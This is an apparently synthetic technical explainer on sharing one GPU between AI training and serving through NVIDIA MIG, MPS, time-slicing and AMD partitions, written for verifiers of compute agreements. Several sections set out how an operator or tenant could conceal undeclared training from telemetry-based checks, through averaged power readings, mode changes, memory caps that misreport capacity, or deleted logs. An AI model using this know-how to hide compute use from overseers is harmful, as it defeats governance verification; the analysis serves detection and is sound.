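# GPU partitioning and time-slicing that mix AI training and serving on one chip

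## Training, serving and the problem of a shared chip

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is the chip that does most of the arithmetic in modern AI. Developers use GPUs to train models and to run the finished models to answer requests, which is called inference or serving. Using one GPU for both during the same period is called co-location, and there are several ways to do it. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip into hardware partitions, its Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes use the chip at the same time, and time-slicing gives each process the whole chip in turn.

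Co-locating training and serving on one chip makes it harder to verify compliance with a regulation or treaty that permits serving but limits training. Such a rule might limit training because training produces new models and changes old ones. A verifier checking how a chip is used may have only its telemetry (readings of power, temperature, memory in use and utilization). When the chip runs one job, the verifier only has to classify that job, but when it runs two, their readings add up or alternate, and the verifier has to decide whether the mixture contains undeclared training.

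Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list a general form of this question as an unsolved problem: can anyone reliably sort compute workloads into training, inference and work unrelated to AI, for instance from signatures in processor utilization? They want a method that protects customers' privacy and still works when customers try to game it. Their question treats the workload as the unit to classify, but on a shared chip the verifier first has to find out how many workloads there are. One rule they had in mind was US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) and which President Trump revoked in January 2025. No agreement in force in late 2026 appears to require this kind of classification, and Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared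 AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, still writes about what agreements on AI compute "will need".

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether nuclear declarations are correct and complete, a standard that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on. A declaration about a shared chip can be correct but incomplete. Suppose an operator declares that a chip serves a certain model, and every user does get answers from that model, but the chip also runs an undeclared training job. Testing the answers would only confirm that the chip serves the declared model and would not reveal the training.

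### The parts of a GPU

NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, a chapter of its guide for GPU programmers, describes the GPU as a device attached to a host, which is an ordinary processor with its own memory. Every application starts on the host, which copies data to the GPU and launches kernels there. A kernel is a single program, such as one matrix multiplication. Its work divides into many blocks, which the GPU spreads over its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the compute units repeated across the chip. A block normally stays on its SM until it finishes.

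NVIDIA (2022) gave preliminary figures for the H100, a data-center GPU that researchers still use in many experiments. The main version has 80 GB of on-board memory and 132 SMs, each with four tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. NVLink, which connects the GPU to other GPUs, carries 900 GB per second in total, and the PCIe connection to the host carries 128 GB per second.

The two most useful figures for telling jobs apart are the chip's peak rate of 16-bit arithmetic, about 1,000 trillion operations per second, and the rate at which it reads memory, about 3 trillion bytes per second. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly 330 operations per byte. A kernel that does much less arithmetic than that on each byte it fetches is memory-bound, meaning the tensor cores are kept waiting for data, while one that does much more is compute-bound.

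### A training step

Training repeats one short cycle up to thousands of times. *Deep Learning Workload Scheduling in GPU Datacenters* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2022) divides the cycle into a forward pass, a backward pass and a parameter update.

In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the model's layers as tokens (words or pieces of words). The GPU processes all the tokens together, so the work is mostly large matrix multiplications that keep the tensor cores busy. Each layer produces intermediate results, called activations, and memory use climbs because the GPU has to keep many of them for the backward pass. At the end, the program compares the model's predictions with the actual text and computes the error.

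The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse. For each layer, it computes the gradients, which measure how the error would change with a small change in each weight and each of the layer's inputs. This is also mostly matrix multiplication. Each layer's saved activations are no longer needed once its gradients are computed, so memory use falls again as the pass proceeds.

Then the optimizer changes the weights. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses them to set the size of the change. It does only a few operations on each number it reads, so memory bandwidth limits its speed and the tensor cores are mostly idle. Each training step therefore has long stretches of dense arithmetic followed by a short one of memory traffic. This pattern is regular enough that, as Gao and colleagues note, profiling a small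 number of iterations is enough to predict the memory pattern of later ones.

A simple rule gives the amount of arithmetic. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter (that is, per weight) for each token, and training takes about 6, an estimate that goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The appendix of *CWM* (2025) has the derivation: each weight costs one multiplication and one addition on the way forward, and the backward pass costs about twice as much because it needs gradients for both the weights and the inputs. Take a model with 24 billion parameters and a text of 1,000 tokens. A forward pass needs about 48 trillion FLOP, or 0.05 seconds at the H100's peak rate. Training on the same text needs 144 trillion, or 0.14 seconds. (The rule leaves out a cost that grows with the length of the text. For a model whose layers are 5,000 numbers wide it stays small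 as long as the text is well under 60,000 tokens.)

A verifier can't use the factor of three to tell training from serving without a trustworthy token count. Reading 3,000 tokens of users' prompts takes as much arithmetic as training on 1,000 tokens, so the total amount of arithmetic alone could come from either.

When training spans several chips, they must also combine their gradients at every step, in an operation called all-reduce. According to the formula in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), each of N chips sends and receives 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the data. With eight chips and 3 GB of gradients, each chip sends a little over 5 GB per step and receives the same amount. Such traffic between chips would be a useful sign of training, but a training job that fits on one chip produces none.

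### Serving

Serving has no backward pass and no optimizer. It has two phases, which load the chip in nearly opposite ways.

The first is prompt processing, or prefill. The GPU runs all the tokens of the user's prompt through the model together and stores a summary of each in the key-value cache in memory for later use. The multiplications are large and the phase is compute-bound, as in the forward pass of a training step. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added beside them. *DeltaServe* (2026) describes LoRA's forward pass, which is a sizeable part of each training step, as structurally the same as prompt processing, except that the GPU has to keep the activations.

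The next phase is token generation, or decode, in which the model produces its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory again. *MOLT* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the weights of Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, which has about 24 billion parameters, as 43.9 GiB, or 47 GB. Reading them once at 3 TB per second takes about 16 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, at 2 FLOP per parameter, would take about 0.05 milliseconds at peak speed. With a single user, the tensor cores therefore have work for roughly 1/330 of the time.

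Operators improve on this by batching, so that one reading of the weights serves many users. A batch of 64 raises the arithmetic to 64 operations per byte of weights, a fifth of what the tensor cores could handle. With several hundred users in the batch, the feed-forward layers, which hold many of the model's weights, become compute-bound. Attention, which relates the new token to the earlier ones, still has to read a separate cache for each user, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as limited by bandwidth at any batch size. Token generation is therefore usually memory-bound, with exceptions at large batches. Kernel-level profiling in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) shows that both attention and feed-forward kernels become memory-bound once generation begins.

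Two papers suggest that an operator can take compute away from token generation with little slowdown. In *RAPID-Serve* (2026), generation performed similarly with half the compute resources, though prompt processing slowed down. *SPAD* (2025) simulated BLOOM-176B, a large open model, at a batch size of 64, and generation took only about 2% longer with 108 cores than with the H100's 132. The second result comes from a simulated chip and covers one configuration, but both agree with the arithmetic above.

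### What fits beside a serving job

A second job can use a chip's spare arithmetic capacity only if it also fits in memory. Serving with 16-bit weights needs 2 bytes per parameter, plus room for the cache. Full training with Adam in mixed precision (16-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic, 32-bit numbers for the update) needs about 16 bytes per parameter. *ZeRO* (2019), the usual source for this figure, counts 2 bytes for the weights, 2 for the gradients, 4 for a 32-bit master copy of the weights, and 4 for each of Adam's two averages. Its example is a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, whose weights take 3 GB. At 16 bytes per parameter, training the same model takes 24 GB, plus memory for activations.

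A 24-billion-parameter model takes 48 GB to serve and 384 GB to train, nearly the memory of five H100s. Full training of that model won't fit in the memory left beside its own serving job, but training a smaller model might. Yang and colleagues found 20 to 31 GiB unused on an H100 serving the Mistral model. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is room to train at most about two billion parameters, and the memory needed for activations lowers that limit.

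LoRA changes the sum much more. Because the original weights stay frozen, the fine-tuning job can read the copy that the server already holds. On the same Mistral model, the state that a LoRA job must keep from step to step came to 0.4 GiB. A step on one example of 1,024 tokens held 15.8 GiB, nearly all of it temporary. Meanwhile the server's own cache moved between 3.9 and 14.8 GiB in under four minutes as requests came and went. A verifier who sees only total memory in use, and sees it rise by ten gigabytes and fall again, has learned very little. (By the reasoning behind the factor of 6, LoRA's arithmetic also drops to around 4 FLOP per parameter per token, since the frozen weights need no gradients.)

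Training by definition changes a model's weights, so a more direct test is to check whether they change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes doing this by monitoring values in memory, and estimates that the method is less than three years from feasible. It warns against using numerical precision to distinguish training from serving, because developers already train large models with 8-bit numbers. LoRA complicates the weight test because it leaves the billions of original weights unchanged, so a monitor would have to find the small matrices that do change.

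### The ordinary reason to add a job

This idle hardware costs money. Some of the idle time comes in gaps of milliseconds, when the tensor cores wait during token generation. The rest occurs because users do not send requests at a steady rate. Yang and colleagues report that over one week the peak load was 4.1 times the mean in one public record of requests, and 1.7 and 3.0 times in two others. Operators add and remove copies of the model to follow the load, but they keep spare capacity because a new copy can take minutes to start and the cache can triple in size within ten seconds. One production system has a default target of 60% GPU utilization.

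Fine-tuning is well suited to filling gaps in serving because nobody is waiting for the next training step, so the job can pause whenever requests surge. It is also in demand. By September 2026, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosted 256,295 repositories of small fine-tuned add-ons. *DeltaServe* proposes using idle serving capacity for fine-tuning. *Harvesting Expert-Parallel Bubbles for Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds more idle time in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts and so leave some GPUs idle while others finish.

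Mixing training and serving is therefore not suspicious in itself. An honest operator has good commercial reasons to run them side by side, and will have software built to interleave them as finely as possible. A verifier cannot treat a chip that is busier than serving should make it as evidence of cheating unless the operator has promised to leave the spare capacity idle, which costs the operator money.

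### Who might be hiding it

Two different parties might conceal training, and they differ in what they can do to the evidence.

A tenant rents a GPU, or a share of one, and controls only the programs inside that share. The operator controls the host machine, the driver and the monitoring software. Unless the tenant breaks into the operator's systems, it can change what its workload looks like but cannot tamper with the readings, and the operator can act as the verifier or help one. Reuel and colleagues note that cloud companies typically collect much high-level data on customers and workloads already, but these companies have difficulty telling which customers are working together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that many apparently separate customers may be a single coordinated actor, so judging each account alone could miss the whole job.

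An operator who wants to hide training is much harder to catch than a tenant. Telemetry normally passes through software that the operator runs, so the readings may be false as well as ambiguous. The verifier then needs evidence the operator cannot alter, such as a statement signed by the hardware (attestation) or readings from a separate instrument. Kimpson tested the second option in a set-up where the operator controls all the software on the GPU, while the verifier owns a probe clamped to the chip's power supply and compares its trace with what the operator has declared. High accuracy on telemetry assumed to be honest is relevant to detecting training by a tenant, but it leaves largely open whether a verifier could detect training that the operator is hiding.

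Kimpson ran training as a second process beside declared serving on one H200, a successor to the H100, and his detector flagged every stretch of training that he scored. However, the driver was switching the whole chip between the two processes. No known experiment tests detection when training and serving run in separate MIG partitions of one chip, so a verifier has to reason about that case from how the partitions work.

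## Hardware partitions with Multi-Instance GPU

NVIDIA introduced MIG with the A100, its Ampere data-center chip, and has kept it in the Hopper (H100, H200), Blackwell (B200, B300) and Rubin generations. The *Concepts* chapter of NVIDIA's MIG guide describes a chip as seven SM slices and eight memory slices. Each SM slice has about a seventh of the SMs, and each memory slice has about an eighth of the memory's capacity and bandwidth, along with the matching part of the cache. An administrator combines slices of both kinds into a GPU instance, which programs treat as a separate GPU.

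Instances come in fixed sizes, called profiles. A profile's name gives its number of SM slices and its memory, so a 3g.40gb instance has three SM slices and 40 GB. The table compares the profiles of the 80 GB A100, from NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles*, with those of the B300 in NVIDIA's GB300 workstations, from its *MIG on DGX Station*. It leaves out a variant of the smallest profile that has extra video hardware.

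| SM slices (of 7) | Memory slices (of 8) | Most instances per chip | A100, 80 GB | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 1g.10gb | 1g.35gb |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1g.20gb | 1g.70gb |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2g.20gb | 2g.70gb |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3g.40gb | 3g.139gb |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4g.40gb | 4g.139gb |
| 7 | 8 | 1 | 7g.80gb | 7g.278gb |

For the second row, NVIDIA's A100 table gives an eighth of the memory, apparently by mistake, since its H100 table gives a quarter. The 80 GB H100 has the same profiles as the A100. The B300's sizes are less settled. An overview NVIDIA published in March 2026 lists 1g.34gb, 2g.67gb and 7g.269gb, and the preliminary figures on NVIDIA's product page differ slightly again. Readers who need exact sizes can get them from the driver on their machine.

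Because compute has seven slices and memory has eight, some layouts waste part of the chip. Two 3g.40gb instances take all the memory but only six of the seven SM slices. NVIDIA's *Getting Started with MIG* shows a sample screen from an H100 where each of these instances has 60 SMs, which leaves 12 of the chip's 132 unused. A 4g.40gb instance next to a 3g.40gb one uses every slice, so that layout would suit an operator who wanted one partition for serving and one for training.

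An administrator can also divide a GPU instance into compute instances. Each compute instance has its own SMs but shares the GPU instance's memory and bandwidth with the others. Programs in different compute instances can give each other direct access to data in memory, which NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations* rules out between GPU instances. Two jobs in separate compute instances can therefore use the same copy of a model.

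### Who can change the layout

To partition a chip, an administrator of the machine first switches the whole GPU into MIG mode and then creates the instances. Only administrators can switch the mode, but they can let ordinary users create and remove instances.

In a cloud, the operator therefore normally decides the layout. The main exception is pass-through, which gives a tenant's virtual machine direct control of a physical GPU. According to NVIDIA (2025), the usual partitioning tools work there as they do on a machine without virtualization. If the operator rents out virtual GPUs, each backed by a partition, an administrator sets MIG mode on the host, as NVIDIA's *Host MIG Provisioning* describes.

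An administrator can turn on MIG mode only when no software, including monitoring software, is using the GPU. For its DGX servers, NVIDIA tells administrators to stop DCGM (its data-center monitoring tool), switch the mode and restart DCGM. A legitimate mode change can therefore leave a gap in the telemetry, and a verifier who relied on DCGM would need an explanation for each gap.

On Ampere chips, switching MIG mode on or off requires a GPU reset, and the setting survives a reboot. Hopper and later chips need no reset, but the setting lasts only until the machine reboots or the driver reloads. On every generation, the instances disappear at a reboot, so administrators often use a script to recreate them.

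While MIG mode is on, administrators can create and remove instances, provided the instances are idle. NVIDIA suggests using seven small instances for serving during the day and one large instance for training at night. Kubernetes, which many companies use to run jobs on clusters, can automate these changes. Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* describes an experimental feature, off by default, that creates and destroys partitions as jobs request them. Even if an operator declares an accurate layout in the morning, it may be out of date by evening, so a verifier needs a dated record of every change.

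### What partitions divide and what they share

MIG divides the memory system as well as the SMs. NVIDIA explains that each instance has its own ports on the chip's internal network, cache banks and memory controllers. A job should therefore keep its cache and bandwidth even when a job in another instance is using all of its own bandwidth. A program crash in one instance should not affect programs in the others.

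Power and temperature readings still cover the whole chip. The sample H100 screen shows one temperature (30 °C), one power reading (141 W) and one power cap (700 W) for a chip with two instances. It lists the memory in use and the number of SMs for each instance, but no power or temperature, so any power figure for a single instance has to be an estimate. NVIDIA shows this screen before starting any program, so the 141 W is presumably close to idle power, which neither instance's work has caused, although an example in a manual is a poor measurement of idle power.

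The same guide doesn't say whether instances share a clock speed. They probably affect each other's speed at least when two jobs together push the chip to its power cap. The chip then has to slow down, and unless it can slow one instance alone, both jobs will run slower. NVIDIA promises "deterministic latency and throughput" for jobs in separate instances on its product page, but doesn't say there whether that holds at the power cap.

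### Why isolation does not help a verifier see

MIG's isolation gives each tenant predictable speed and some security from the other tenants, whatever they run. NVIDIA advertises MIG for running training and inference on one GPU at the same time. A verifier needs to know what each tenant is running, but isolation doesn't reveal that and can even remove evidence of it.

A verifier could look for hidden training by sending test requests to a declared serving job and timing the answers. A training job that shares the same memory bandwidth competes with the serving job and slows its answers whenever training is active. If the two jobs run in separate GPU instances, most of that slowdown should disappear, leaving the verifier with less evidence of the training. This prediction follows from the design, but no known experiment has tested it with training and serving.

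Renting a partition on the same chip would also reveal little about the other partitions. A container (a packaged program with restricted access to the machine) that is assigned one instance shows only that instance on its status screen. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips, operators can also protect each instance with confidential computing, which is meant to keep a tenant's data unreadable even to the operator.

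Partitions limit what a hidden job can use. A training job in a 1g.10gb instance can't use idle SMs or spare memory from a serving job in another instance. If the telemetry has not been falsified, the verifier can also check instances that the operator has declared empty. In the sample screen, an instance with nothing running uses 44 of 40,448 MiB, while a training job would typically occupy gigabytes. DCGM can report activity for each instance as well.

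These checks work less well on an instance that the operator has declared as serving, because it is expected to be busy. MPS also runs inside MIG instances, so a training process can share the serving job's partition. The verifier then can't use the partition boundary to tell the two apart.

### How large a training job fits

At 16 bytes per parameter, a 40 GB instance can hold full training of a model with at most 2.5 billion parameters, and a 10 GB instance about 0.6 billion. Activations lower both limits. (The profile names are rounded. Each 3g.40gb instance in the H100 sample has 42.4 billion bytes, enough for 2.65 billion parameters.)

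Half of an 80 GB chip could serve a 15-billion-parameter model, with 30 GB for weights and 10 GB for the cache, while the other half trained a model with one or two billion parameters. On the B300, the smallest instance can fully train a model of up to about 2.2 billion parameters, and a 139 GB instance can fully train one of up to about 8.7 billion.

Whether the two jobs share a GPU instance matters more for LoRA, because a LoRA job can't read the server's copy of the frozen weights from another instance and has to load its own. For the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model that Yang and colleagues studied, the weights take 47 GB and a training step on 1,024 tokens takes another 17 GB. The 64 GB total doesn't fit in either half of an 80 GB chip, at least with 16-bit weights. The job should just fit in a 70 GB instance on a B300, with another instance serving the same model.

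Compute also limits what a partition can do. A 3g.40gb instance has 60 of an H100's 132 SMs, which gives it a peak of roughly 450 trillion operations per second. At that speed it would take about 7,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order. A single partition is enough for fine-tuning or training a small model. Anyone training a frontier model would have to combine a very large number of partitions, and the feasibility of that depends on how well they can communicate.

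### Links between chips

GPUs that train a model together normally exchange data over NVLink through peer-to-peer access, in which one GPU reads or writes another's memory directly. MIG disables this access between GPUs, but the details depend on the GPU generation.

On the H100 and later chips, NVLink does not come up while MIG is on, according to NVIDIA's manual for Fabric Manager, the software that manages NVLink switches in multi-GPU servers. In one virtualization set-up in the manual, the A100's links stay down if MIG was already on when the operator activated the group of GPUs, which implies that they can be up if MIG came on afterwards. But active links don't help a training job much, because NVIDIA's 2025 guide rules out peer-to-peer access between GPUs in MIG mode, over NVLink or PCIe. NVIDIA also excludes MIG-backed virtual GPUs from its NVLink switches on eight-GPU boards from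 the A100 to the B300.

A later edition of the guide says that driver version R570 allows peer-to-peer access between instances on the same GPU, but still not between instances on different GPUs, or between an instance and a GPU without MIG. It also says that MIG does not currently support NCCL, the NVIDIA library that most multi-GPU training uses for operations such as all-reduce. NVIDIA tells administrators to remove every instance and turn MIG off to restore NVLink on a B300 workstation.

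Instances can still communicate over the network using GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the host's processor. According to a reply in *A100 MIG inter-instance communication*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, distributed training might be possible this way but would be much less efficient than using a larger instance or turning MIG off.

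The loss of efficiency depends on the model. For example, a model with 2.5 billion parameters is small enough for each 40 GB instance to hold a full copy, if activations are ignored. Its 16-bit gradients take 5 GB, so in an all-reduce across many instances, each instance sends nearly 10 GB per step. That takes about 0.02 seconds over an H100's NVLink, at 450 GB per second in each direction, and 0.2 seconds over a network card that carries 50 GB per second. In 0.2 seconds, a 3g.40gb instance at peak speed could train on about 6,000 tokens. If each instance processed 60,000 tokens per step, communication over the network card would add only around 10% to the time, provided that the instance had the card to itself and the developer had a working substitute for NCCL.

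Losing NVLink does not by itself prevent many partitions from training a small model together. It is a much bigger obstacle for a model that doesn't fit in one instance. Developers then have to split the model across instances, which exchange data many times within each step, and the arithmetic has to wait for the slower network each time. Anyone training a frontier model would almost certainly use whole GPUs with MIG off, because these models are far too large for one instance.

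This gives MIG some value as a restriction. If a verifier could be sure that a group of serving chips stayed in MIG mode, large-scale training on those chips would be very unlikely. The verifier would need continuous, trustworthy evidence of the setting, such as attestation, because Hopper and later chips can leave MIG mode without a reset. Training spread over several partitioned chips would also have to send gradients over the network, where a verifier may be able to measure the traffic independently of the GPU.

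### AMD's partition modes

AMD's data-center GPUs divide along the boundaries between their pieces of silicon. The MI300X has eight compute dies and eight stacks of memory. AMD's *GPU partitioning* describes separate settings for dividing the compute dies and the memory. The compute setting presents the chip as one, two, four or eight equal logical GPUs, so it can't produce unequal layouts like MIG's four slices beside three. AMD lists the same compute modes for the newer MI325X, MI350X and MI355X.

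The memory setting determines which memory stacks each logical GPU uses. In the default mode, all the logical GPUs use all the stacks. AMD's *Quick Start Guide to Partitioning MI300X GPUs* says the finest mode the MI300X supports divides the memory into four regions of 48 GB each. With eight logical GPUs, two share each region, so a job may share memory capacity and bandwidth with a neighbour, which separate MIG instances avoid. AMD also supports dividing the memory into two halves of 96 GB, each enough for full training of about six billion parameters, not counting activations.

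Changing either setting requires administrator rights and an idle GPU. Changing the memory setting also requires reloading the driver, which applies the new setting to every GPU in the linked group. Quick changes are therefore harder to make unnoticed than on recent NVIDIA chips, although AMD plans to allow changes to the compute setting while other jobs are running.

AMD's readings have the same basic limit as NVIDIA's. Logical GPUs share a thermal budget and the PCIe connection to the host, and the power reading covers the whole physical GPU, but AMD says clock speeds and utilization are available for each partition. Whole-chip readings are available only through the first logical GPU, so a tenant using any other can't see the chip's total power. Tenants in virtual machines also can't check the layout, because the host's software deliberately hides the real partition mode from them.

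## Sharing a chip without partitions: time-slicing and Multi-Process Service

Two jobs can also share an NVIDIA GPU that has no partitions. By default, they take turns using all of its SMs (time-slicing), but MPS lets kernels from both run at the same time. Under time-slicing, almost all of the chip's active power at any instant comes from one job, while under MPS it often comes from both.

### Time-slicing

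Each process (running program) that uses the GPU has its own context. According to *GCAPS* (2024), a context consists of an address space (the memory addresses the process can use) and other state the GPU needs to run the process's work. In time-slicing, the GPU runs kernels from one context for a short time, then switches to the next. *Architecture*, a chapter of NVIDIA's MPS guide, says that only kernels from the same context can run at the same time.

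That rule applies only to kernels. Gilman and Walls (2021), in *Characterizing Concurrency Mechanisms for NVIDIA GPUs under Deep Learning Workloads*, ran training and inference together on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU. One inference job took much longer to copy data to and from the GPU when it was taking turns with a training job, so the two processes were still competing for the connection that carries the data.

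A turn ends when its time runs out or when the process has no work left. In *Berth*, Khodabandehlou, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) measured both cases on an A100, where the default turn lasts about 2 ms. One process ran 61 ms matrix multiplications back to back, while a second launched a tiny kernel at random moments. The tiny kernel took 0.05 ms on an idle chip and typically 0.27 ms beside the multiplications, so a switch takes about 0.2 ms. The longest delay was 2.26 ms, or one full turn plus a switch. The GPU therefore interrupts a long kernel when its turn ends, so other processes don't have to wait for the kernel to finish.

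Early switches favour training because a training job nearly always has kernels waiting, so it gets the gaps in the serving job's work as well as every other turn. In the same tests, ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, took 5.3 ms to answer a request but kept the GPU busy for only 68% of that time.

Administrators can choose among four turn lengths for the whole GPU. With the two longest, the tiny kernel waited up to 34 and 43 ms. Khodabandehlou and colleagues also shortened one process's turns without administrator rights, and NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service* documentation now lists weighted time-slicing. A verifier shouldn't assume that turns are equal or that they last 2 ms.

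Kubernetes can advertise one time-sliced GPU as several "replicas" and allocate them separately. But NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* says the GPU gives every process an equal share of time, and each tenant can start any number of processes. A tenant with one of four replicas may therefore get much more than a quarter of the chip, and the number of replicas declared for training is a poor measure of how much training takes place.

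### What stays in memory between turns

*Towards Fully-fledged GPU Multitasking via Proactive Memory Scheduling* (2025) describes how the GPU switches between jobs. When a turn expires, the GPU's command processor interrupts the compute units, which stop the running kernel. A small software routine saves that kernel's working state to the GPU's memory and ends the kernel. The GPU then starts the next job's kernel, restores its saved state and continues running it. *GCAPS* attributes most of the switching overhead to flushing caches and saving registers, the small, very fast storage inside each SM.

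Gilman and Walls suspect instead that each process keeps its registers between turns. When they started two processes whose kernels together needed more registers than an SM has, the second crashed with an out-of-memory error. They inferred this from crashes on a consumer chip, so it may not apply to data-center GPUs.

The accounts agree on the main memory, which matters more to a verifier. A switch doesn't move a job's weights, optimizer state or key-value cache off the chip, and it would be far too short to do so: in 0.2 ms, an H100's connection to the host can carry only about 13 MB in each direction. Both jobs normally have to fit in memory together, and Gilman and Walls had to reduce their training batches to make room for inference. (There are exceptions, because NVIDIA GPUs since the Pascal generation can move data to and from the host on demand.)

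Total memory in use therefore includes the training job's data even while that job is waiting its turn. A second process also adds a small fixed amount for its context. OLCF's *Introduction to CUDA's Multi-Process Service (MPS)*, a 2021 slide deck from a US supercomputing centre, gives the size of a context on the older V100 as about 300 MB plus the program's code, before any data.

### What a one-second reading shows

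With turns of 2 ms and switches of 0.2 ms, about 450 turns fit in a second, and even at the longest setting more than 20 do. Suppose the chip draws 400 W during serving turns and 600 W during training turns. If each job gets half the time, power averaged over one second is about 500 W, which a single steady job could also draw.

Averaged readings can still show slower patterns. BERT-large, a language model, took about 0.6 seconds per training step alone on the A100 (1.62 steps per second), so at half speed a step would take about 1.2 seconds. Readings taken ten times a second would each average about 45 turns, but they could still show a phase of the training step that lasted several tenths of a second. To separate individual turns, an instrument would have to take several readings within 2 ms, at a point in the power supply where the current changes that quickly.

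This reasoning applies only to time-slicing, which Kimpson's experiment also used. His detector's success is weaker evidence that it would work under MPS, where the two jobs draw power at the same time and even a very fast instrument would measure their combined draw.

### How MPS runs two jobs at once

MPS consists of a control program, a server process and client code in NVIDIA's driver library. Programs need no changes, because this code connects them to the control program when they start, if it is running. Khodabandehlou and colleagues explain that all clients of a server then share each turn on the GPU, so it never switches between them. The clients' kernels can run on different SMs, share an SM or run while another client has no kernel running.

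Before the Volta generation of 2017, MPS clients sent their work through the server and shared one address space. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* warns that a faulty kernel on those chips could overwrite another process's data without triggering an error. From Volta on, each client has its own address space and submits work directly to the GPU. Volta also raised the maximum number of clients from 16 to 48, and NVIDIA's current edition gives a limit of 60 client contexts per GPU with default settings.

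By default, an MPS server accepts processes from only one user. An administrator can lift that restriction, but NVIDIA recommends doing so only where isolation between users doesn't matter. The earlier edition recommends MPS only for processes that cooperate as a single application. Two jobs sharing a chip through MPS will therefore usually belong to the same tenant or operator.

The main control over compute is the active-thread percentage, which limits how much of the GPU's thread capacity a client can use but doesn't reserve any of it. A client with a 30% cap may get less when the chip is busy, and its kernels may run on the same SMs as another client's. For n clients, NVIDIA suggests a cap of 100%/(0.5n), which is twice an equal share. With one training job and one serving job, that comes to 100%, so neither is capped and the division between them depends on which kernels arrive.

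MPS can also cap each client's memory, and requests beyond the cap fail with an out-of-memory error. NVIDIA's *MPS v3 Memory Partitioning* describes a newer version for Linux that sets a soft and a hard memory limit for each container. Memory below the soft limit is guaranteed. A job can borrow more, up to the hard limit, but MPS may terminate the job if another one needs the memory. With these limits active, memory queries from a container return its limit instead of the chip's physical memory. Monitoring software inside the serving container could therefore report less memory than the GPU the verifier is checking actually has.

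### Missing isolation

MPS does not divide memory bandwidth. According to OLCF's slides, the active-thread percentage applies only to SMs. A training job capped at 30% can still use much of the bandwidth, for instance during its optimizer update, and slow token generation in the serving job. Timed test requests might reveal the slowdown, but ordinary load also delays answers, so a delay alone would be weak evidence of training.

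Faults also spread between clients. If one client causes a fatal GPU fault, MPS reports the fault to every client on that GPU without identifying which client caused it. All of those clients have to exit before the server accepts new work, so a crash in an undeclared training job could interrupt the declared serving job. For a memory fault, MPS logs the process that caused it, but an operator hiding the job could delete the log.

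### Fixed SMs under MPS

On Ampere and later chips, MPS can also reserve SMs through static SM partitioning. According to NVIDIA's *Common Tasks*, other clients can't borrow reserved SMs, even idle ones. An administrator assigns SMs in blocks, which contain eight SMs each on Hopper and later data-center chips. An H100 with 132 SMs has at most 16 blocks, so the division can be finer than MIG's sevenths.

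This covers only part of what MIG isolates. The reserved SMs still share the chip's memory bandwidth. From driver version r610, a fault that starts in one partition's SMs no longer stops clients in the others, but NVIDIA does not promise that for every kind of fault. Administrators can't remove a partition that clients are using, and according to NVIDIA's *MPS v3 Interface*, they can't create one on a GPU with active clients.

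Some Blackwell chips can also be divided into locality domains, which place a job's SMs near the memory it uses. NVIDIA says the feature splits each GPU in its B200 and B300 servers into two devices with 70 SMs each, without strict isolation of memory or performance. It needs no administrator rights. NVIDIA's usual status tool, nvidia-smi, does not show the two devices, so a verifier would have to query MPS itself to detect the division.

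### The three forms compared

The timeline below is a simplified example that leaves out switching time. Two serving requests arrive at 0 and 16 ms and need 5 and 4 ms of work, respectively, on half of the chip's SMs. The training job always has work to run. A and B are the two halves of the SMs, S is a serving kernel, T is a training kernel and a dot is idle time.

```
                 0 ms    8 ms    16 ms
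                 |       |       |
Time-slicing  A  SSTTSSTTSTTTTTTTSSTTSSTT
              B  ..TT..TT.TTTTTTT..TT..TT

MPS           A  SSSSSTTTTTTTTTTTTTSSSSTT
              B  TTTTTTTTTTTTTTTTTTTTTTTT

MIG           A  SSSSS...........SSSS....
              B  TTTTTTTTTTTTTTTTTTTTTTTT
```

Under time-slicing, the first request takes 9 ms because training gets every other turn, and half the chip is idle during the serving turns. MPS fills that half with training, but it can't interrupt a running kernel, so the second request waits 2 ms for training kernels to finish. MIG avoids the wait by leaving the serving partition idle between requests.

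| | Time-slicing | MPS (Volta and later) | MIG (separate GPU instances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do both jobs' kernels run at once? | No | Yes, even on the same SM | Yes, on separate SMs |
| Memory isolation | Separate address spaces, no fixed share of capacity | Separate address spaces, optional caps on capacity | Separate address spaces and a fixed share of capacity |
| Bandwidth guarantee | None, though a job's kernels have the chip to themselves during its turn | None | A fixed share |
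| Fault isolation | NVIDIA promises none | None by default, partial with reserved SMs | Yes |
| How the division changes | With the number of active processes and their turn lengths | Through caps on clients, or by recreating SM partitions that no client is using | An administrator recreates idle instances |

An operator can also combine time-slicing and MPS. Khodabandehlou and colleagues ran several serving jobs together under MPS while a training job outside MPS took turns with the group. An operator can therefore correctly declare that serving uses MPS while a time-sliced process runs on the same chip.

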